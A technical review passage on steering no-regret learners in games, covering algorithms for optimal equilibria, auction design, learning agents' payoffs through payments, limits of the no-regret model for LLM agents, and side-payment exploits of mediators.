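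Zhang and colleagues compared their single-game method with the linear programs of Zhang and Sandholm on 23 game instances and seven equilibrium concepts. Each run had a one-hour limit. The main comparison required a precision of 1 percent of the game's payoff range, and a second required 0.1 percent.

| Game and equilibrium | Linear program, 1% | Learning, 1% | Linear program, 0.1% | Learning, 0.1% |
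|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player Leduc poker (12,688 nodes), EFCE | 21 min 25 s | 6.84 s | 26 min 52 s | 22.31 s |
| Bridge endgame (910,737 nodes), EFCE | Over 1 hour | 13.46 s | Over 1 hour | 26.28 s |
| Battleship (254,239 nodes), certification | 37 s | 40.45 s | 39 s | 1 min 24 s |
| Sheriff (4,269 nodes), communication | 1 min 33 s | 59.63 s | 1 min 51 s | 10 min 8 s |

Learning was often more than ten times faster, particularly for the kinds of equilibrium where finding the best one is NP-hard. The evidence is weaker for communication and certification equilibria. Zhang and colleagues judge that greater precision does not change the results qualitatively, but in this Sheriff game learning goes from being faster to being five times slower.

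Each learning time is also the fastest of eight runs, from two algorithms with four step sizes each. Someone who didn't know which setting to choose could run all eight side by side, which would take about eight times as much computation. For the EFCE in Leduc poker at 1 percent, that would still take under a minute.

Learning does not remove the underlying hardness either. In one ridesharing game with only 6,274 nodes, the mediator's decision problem has 124 million edges for an EFCE and 1.6 million for a communication equilibrium. Learning solved that game in 23 seconds but timed out on another ridesharing game of almost the same size.

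Another limitation is that an approximate equilibrium can have a higher value than any exact one. In Chicken, allowing each driver to gain up to 0.2 by disobeying raises the best total payoff from 10.5 to 10.8. In some games the difference is much larger, so a small tolerance does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the optimal value.

These runtimes date from 2023. The complexity results of 2025 and 2026 show which problems are hard but do not provide a faster practical method. In 2025, Cheval and colleagues listed practical approaches to optimal EFCEs, the newest from 2022. Their paper was not a survey of algorithms, so this is only weak evidence that nobody has improved on the 2023 method.

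### Designing auctions

The same contest can be used to design an auction. The mediator becomes the seller, who decides who wins and what they pay, and the direct strategy is to report truthfully what an item is worth. The deviator looks for profitable lies.

Zhang and colleagues first considered two bidders competing for one item in each of two rounds. Each bidder has a total budget of 1 and values each item at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, with equal probability. Truthful bidding is optimal in a single second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, but it generally isn't when the budget must last two rounds, because money spent on the first item can't be spent on the second.

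After 10,000 rounds of learning with $\lambda=25$, the computed auction gave bidders almost no reason to lie and earned more than every second-price auction in the comparison. A first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, would have earned more if bidders were truthful, but real bidders would bid below their true values.

The computed auction gives an item away for free 8 percent of the time. This can encourage bidders to use their budgets earlier and so bid more competitively. Economists had recently found the same device by hand.

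In a four-round version, the bidders again had budgets of 1, with values between 0 and 0.5 for each item. This version was too large for methods that store every strategy, so Zhang and colleagues combined the binary search with PSRO, a deep reinforcement learning method that repeatedly trains new strategies against those it has already found. On the two-round auction, this method gave nearly the same results as the earlier computation. On the four-round auction, it found a revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. The four-round result is less certain than the two-round one, because a neural network may miss a profitable lie, in which case the true revenue could be lower.

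### Learning the target while paying the players

OnlineSteer, from the steering paper, combines the two lines of work. Its mediator starts with an objective but no target equilibrium, and learns what to recommend while the players learn whether to obey. As before, the payments and the directness gap must vanish, but now the average value of the objective must also approach its value at the best equilibrium.

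In each round, the mediator's own no-regret algorithm chooses a way of giving advice, $\mu^{(t)}$. The mediator then pays the players by the rule of FullFeedbackSteer, including its small bonus $\alpha$. After seeing their strategies $x^{(t)}$, it scores every possible way of giving advice by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}u_0(\mu,d)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[u_i(\mu,x_i^{(t)},d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big],$$

and passes these scores to its learning algorithm.

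This is the score from the contest divided by $\lambda$, with real players in the deviator's place. Players can take that role because the payments leave each of them facing the same choice, apart from the bonus, as if everyone else obeyed. A player pursuing its own payoff is therefore also looking for profitable ways to disobey.

Suppose that the mediator in Chicken keeps advising both drivers to swerve, and both learn to drive straight instead. With $\lambda=1$, this advice scores $12-2=10$. Advising one driver to swerve and the other to drive straight scores $9+2=11$, because the total payoff is 9 and a driver who ignored the advice to swerve would lose 2 by crashing. The mediator therefore starts to recommend unequal outcomes more often, which makes it riskier to ignore the advice to swerve.

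Let $\varepsilon$ be the combined average regret of the mediator and the players, with the players' part multiplied by 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall in the objective are all at most

$$7\lambda^*|Z|^{4/3}\varepsilon^{1/3},$$

where $|Z|$ is the number of endings in the game with advice. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the bound shrinks like $T^{-1/6}$, compared with $T^{-1/4}$ for a known target. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes a million times as many rounds. With two players, ten endings and $\lambda^*=1$, the bound does not fall below 1 until about $10^{15}$ rounds.

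The mediator could converge faster if it could tune $\lambda$ and the bonus to the critical multiplier $\lambda^*$. But $\lambda^*$ depends on the game, and the mediator does not know it in advance. Even in Chicken, calculating the value of 3/4 required the best equilibrium. OnlineSteer instead sets $\lambda$ proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$, which exceeds $\lambda^*$ in any game once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and shrinks the bonus in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

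Learning the target during play helps when players consider only some ways of disobeying. As long as they also consider obeying, the mediator's objective converges to the best value possible with those players, even if the mediator doesn't know which ways of disobeying they consider. For example, if both drivers in Chicken always followed advice, the mediator would learn to recommend swerving to both every time, and their total payoff would approach 12 instead of 10.5.

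OnlineSteer needs full feedback in extensive-form games. The mediator can score advice it did not give only if it knows how the players would have responded, including at points the game never reached. The payment rule depends on the same information.

In a variant for normal-form games, where seeing the players' moves is enough, the mediator learns only from the recommendations it makes. It occasionally recommends random actions and sets the payments so that each player's total payoff is 2 for obeying and 1 for disobeying, whatever the others do. This gives players a reason to follow even recommendations they would otherwise seldom receive. The variant also achieves a rate of $T^{-1/6}$. Zhang and colleagues left online steering from observed moves in game trees as an open problem.

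## What steering assumes about the mediator and the agents

OnlineSteer's mediator starts without a target, but it knows what every outcome is worth to every player. Without this knowledge, it could not tell which outcomes are equilibria, so it would not know which outcomes it could keep the players at without paying them forever.

### Learning payoffs by paying

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues show that the mediator of a normal-form game can learn the agents' payoffs by adjusting the payments it offers them. For example, a single agent might have two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.2. The mediator starts by offering 1 for either action. In each round it lowers the payment for the action the agent plays and raises the other payment by the same amount. The agent at first prefers the action worth 0.8, so the payment for that action falls until the other becomes more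 attractive, and then the adjustment reverses. The average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3. Both actions then bring in a total of 1.5, so the difference between the payments, 0.6, equals the difference between the payoffs.

This works because the mediator and the agent are playing a zero-sum game over the agent's total income. If both have no regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, and the mediator's only equilibrium strategy is to make the actions equally attractive. The mediator doesn't need to know the payoffs, because it chooses which way to adjust the payments based only on what the agent does.

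A no-regret learner need not respond promptly to a change in payments, which is a problem for the more obvious method of raising the payment for the second action until the agent starts choosing it. If the payments have changed over time and the agent has followed them well, it may have earned 100 more than any fixed action would have. Its regret is then −100, and the no-regret condition hardly limits what it does for the next 100 rounds or so.

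With several agents, the mediator studies one agent's payoffs at a time and pays each of the others 2 for playing a prescribed action. It also sends each agent a signal, which either names the action to play or indicates that the mediator is studying that agent's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent has no regret over the rounds in which it receives any given signal. An agent therefore cannot build up negative regret while the mediator studies another agent and then use it to play arbitrarily when its own payoffs are being studied. Whether payments alone would be enough is an open question.

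Halving the error in the estimated payoffs takes about four times as many rounds. The number of rounds also grows polynomially with the number of action combinations, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each. Yorulmaz and Başar later reduced this dependence from the fifth power to the first, and the lower bounds leave little room for further improvement.

The mediator can learn only how an agent's payoffs from its own actions compare. Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt also receives 1 whenever the other hunts hare. A hunter cannot affect this extra payoff, so both behave as before and the mediator cannot detect it. But hunting hare together is now worth 3/2 to each hunter, more than the 1 they each get from hunting stag together. So a mediator that wants to maximize the agents' total payoff can't work out its objective from their behavior. It has to know the objective from the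 start, as both papers assume.

### Steering a game tree from observed moves

The steering paper left open whether a mediator that sees only the players' moves can compute the best equilibrium of a game tree while steering the players to it. Yorulmaz and Başar have since shown that this is possible for extensive-form correlated equilibria (EFCEs), even if the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs, provided the players meet a stronger condition than no regret. Their mediator knows the rules of the game, the chance probabilities and its own objective.

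Their algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, sets aside about $T^{3/4}$ of the first $T$ rounds for learning. This is 1,000 of the first 10,000 rounds, but only about 32,000 of the first million. In these rounds the mediator tests payments. If an agent's actions are again worth 0.8 and 0.2, the second falls short by 0.6, but the mediator starts out knowing only that the shortfall is between 0 and 1. It offers 0.25 for the second action in many rounds and 0.75 in many others. At 0.25 the action brings in only 0.45, so the agent seldom plays it, and the mediator can conclude that the shortfall is at least 0.17, allowing for some regret. At 0.75 the action brings in 0.95, which may be too close to 0.8 for a clear result. The two offers are far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear result, and the mediator then repeats the procedure on the narrower range.

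In a game tree, the mediator pays the other players to follow a fixed plan while it tests one player's decision. It cannot see whether they would have followed the plan on paths the game did not take, so it promises the tested player a larger payment if another player deviates. Unseen deviations then cannot make an alternative less attractive than it would be under the plan. The test counts only rounds that reach the tested decision, and halving the probability of reaching it quadruples the bound on the number of rounds.

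The mediator uses its latest estimates to play both sides itself in the game between mediator and deviator, so the players never have to reveal their strategies. In the steering rounds, it bases its advice on the average result so far and sets payments by the TrajectorySteer rule.

With high probability, the directness gap and the shortfall in the objective shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In OnlineSteer, where the mediator observes whole strategies, all three shrink like $T^{-1/6}$, so the newer guarantee is better for outcomes but worse for payments. The cap on a single payment also grows with the planned number of rounds, reaching 160 for two players and 100 million rounds in a game where no payoff exceeds 1.

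These rates don't show how heavily they depend on the size of the game. The mediator tests every combination of the players' complete plans. If two players each face ten two-way decisions, each has 1,024 plans, which makes more than a million combinations.

The stronger condition is that players must have no regret within each context, a label that the mediator announces. Every test gets a new context, and all the steering rounds share one more. In the model, players keep a separate learning record for each context and start afresh when a new one appears, although the underlying game is the same. An ordinary no-regret learner might carry its experience over, and the theorem would then not apply. Yorulmaz and Başar name a more standard condition as a goal for future work, so the question remains open for no-regret learners in general.

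The algorithm was tested on a Stag Hunt and on two-player Kuhn poker, with players that learn by CFR+. In the Stag Hunt, the players began following advice almost immediately, but the advice was close to random at first and took much longer to concentrate on stag. In poker, both gaps and the average payment fell over 50,000 steering rounds after an unsteady start. The reported averages leave out the learning rounds, so they don't show the full cost of steering players whose payoffs are unknown.

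### Targets that are not equilibria

Payments can vanish only if the players have no reason to leave the target once they reach it. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows the conditions, can send a public signal about them, and wants both players to invest every time.

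Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. When the players invest together, each earns 0.6 in good conditions and loses 0.8 in bad ones, while staying out earns 0. A player who always invests therefore loses 0.1 per round on average. No signal can change this, because the mediator wants the player to invest whatever the signal is. The player would regret not having stayed out unless the mediator paid at least 0.1 per round forever. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that some games of this kind require constant average payments. They also propose a signaling stage before play, which speeds up convergence by a constant factor but does not remove the need to pay.

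Paying forever can still be worthwhile for the mediator. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues define a correlated equilibrium with payments as a rule for recommending actions and a rule for paying, under which every player does best by following the recommendations. The mediator looks for the equilibrium that maximizes the outcome's value to it minus the payments. For example, in Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, two agents jointly provide a service. A mediator that pays each agent 1 per round to maintain the highest quality gains overall if that quality is worth over 2 per round more to it than the lowest quality.

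Against some no-regret learners, even a mediator that knows the game cannot do better in the long run than the best correlated equilibrium with payments. A mediator that starts without knowing the players' payoffs can approach that value, with a gap that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. It estimates the payoffs, computes the best plan for the estimated game and adds a little to each payment to cover its errors.

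### Steering without an outside payer

A player who cannot pay the others can still influence them through its own moves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to the strategy that serves it best, given that the other will choose the best reply. A player who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can, under mild conditions, do nearly as well as in this equilibrium. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that this is impossible in general if the payoffs are unknown. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the first player uses, some no-regret learner keeps it below the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the games. The learner can hide its payoffs because the no-regret condition still allows a small amount of regret.

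The first player can succeed if it also knows enough about how the learner updates its strategy. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies when a player who knows both the payoffs and the learning rule can lead a single learner to any mixture of all the learner's actions. The rule belongs to a standard family that favors actions with high total payoffs so far. The player must have a strategy that uses all its own actions and makes the learner indifferent, and it must be able to tilt the learner's payoffs away from indifference in every direction.

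The Stag Hunt meets both conditions. A hunter who hunts stag half the time leaves a learning partner indifferent. Hunting stag more often than that draws the partner toward stag, and hunting it less often draws the partner toward hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the other does. No strategy can make the learner indifferent, so the other player cannot lead it to cooperate through moves alone.

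*Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) lets the owners of no-regret agents decide how much their agents pay one another for each outcome. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1/3 when both defect. If player 1's agent offers slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation, player 2's agent learns to cooperate while player 1's continues to defect. Player 1 ends up with almost 5/3 and player 2 with slightly more than 1/3. The payments never stop, but player 1 funds them from its gains.

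Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such payments always benefit the players in two-player games, but others may lose. For example, in a second-price auction, the bidders' agents can use payments to collude and leave the auctioneer with almost no revenue.

### Do real agents fit the no-regret model?

The no-regret assumption allows even for players who conspire to exhaust the mediator's budget. But it requires each player to do well against every possible sequence of events. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider this unrealistic for agents with limited memory, including people, who tend to give recent experience too much weight. They study agents whose next strategy depends only on the current strategies and rewards.

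Such agents can have large regret. Suppose an opponent alternates between A and B, and a player who wants to match the opponent's move always copies the previous one. The player never succeeds, but would have succeeded half the time by always playing A.

The mediator needs different knowledge to steer these agents, and Huang and colleagues give it a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It practices on simulations and then gets one attempt with the real agents, during which it can adapt to how they respond. It aims for a good final strategy after a fixed number of rounds at a reasonable cost, so its guarantees are not directly comparable with guarantees that average payments vanish.

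The evidence on language models is mixed. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested language models on sequences of decisions and in repeated games. In many cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and the models' play often approached an equilibrium. But GPT-4 failed on some simple sequences, and the researchers declined to say whether language models are no-regret learners. Experiments alone could not establish that they are, because the definition covers every possible sequence. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its failures are weak evidence about current agents.

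An agent's regret may depend on more than its model. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varied the record of past play given to agents in a routing game. The record showed either payoffs or regret, and either the agent's own moves or everyone's. If such choices affect regret, a mediator would have to know how an agent's developer has set it up as well as which model it uses.

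Developers might instead train agents to have low regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends Park and colleagues' training method, though it still describes regret minimization as an unsolved problem for language models. The theory shows that this training can produce known learning algorithms, but only in single-layer models.

Capable agents might also fit a different model better. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers agents that predict the other players' moves from past play and respond well to those predictions. In theory, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. Such agents can consider how their moves will affect later rounds, which regret does not measure.

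### Agents and owners who anticipate the mediator

An agent that looks ahead might hold out for a larger payment, and regret does not measure what it could gain by doing so. Regret takes the mediator's past offers as given and measures only what another fixed strategy would have earned from them.

An owner can exploit a mediator that infers payoffs from behavior, even with a no-regret agent. Suppose the owner of one hunter programs it to value hare at 1 and a shared stag at 0.8. The mediator will conclude that it must pay this hunter at least 0.2 per round to keep it hunting stag. If the mediator pays, the owner collects the money on top of the stag's true value of 1. If the mediator considers the price too high, both hunters may end up with hare.

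If owners can pay each other, one can also pay another to deviate and then collect the mediator's payment for complying alone. Suppose the mediator in Chicken wants driver 1 to swerve and driver 2 to drive straight, an equilibrium in which they get 2 and 7. It promises 7 to a driver who complies when the other does not, plus a bonus small enough to ignore here. Driver 1 offers driver 2 a payment of 3 for swerving. Driver 2 accepts, because swerving now brings in 9 (6 from the game and 3 from driver 1) instead of 7. Driver 1 gets 6 from the game and 7 from the mediator, and keeps 10 after paying driver 2.

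Neither driver can gain by switching alone, so neither has any regret, and the mediator pays 7 in every round. This does not contradict the steering theorems, because the side payment changes the drivers' payoffs so that the target is no longer an equilibrium. But a mediator that knows only the original game cannot rule out such a deal. Kolumbus and colleagues do not consider an outside mediator, and the steering theorems do not cover side payments.

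### The mediator's objective

The theorems hold for any objective, including harmful ones. The proof that some targets require advice uses a mediator that aims to minimize the players' joint payoff.

The payment rule that moves hunters from hare to stag can also move them back. If hare is the target, a hunter whose partner still hunts stag gets 1/2 from the hare and slightly more than 1 from the mediator, compared with 1 for hunting stag. Once both have switched, the mediator pays only the small bonus. Each hunter then gets half as much from the game as when both hunted stag, and neither can gain by returning to stag alone, even if the payments stop.

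One reply is that the mediator never fines anyone and no player can gain by deviating from the target. Each player therefore gets at least as much as it could guarantee by itself, which is 1/2 in the Stag Hunt.

This protects the hunters only against outcomes that they could improve on individually. They can still lose what they had achieved together and end up worse off than if the mediator had never intervened.

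The reply also leaves out everyone who is not a player. Zhang, Du and Dong warn that a trader could steer competing algorithms toward prices that profit the trader, or that someone could steer routing programs into causing congestion. Making the players worse off can also be good, as when a mediator moves sellers from a high-price equilibrium to a low-price one, which reduces their profits but helps their customers. The sellers have no profitable deviation at either price, so the equilibrium condition does not determine whose interests the mediator should serve.
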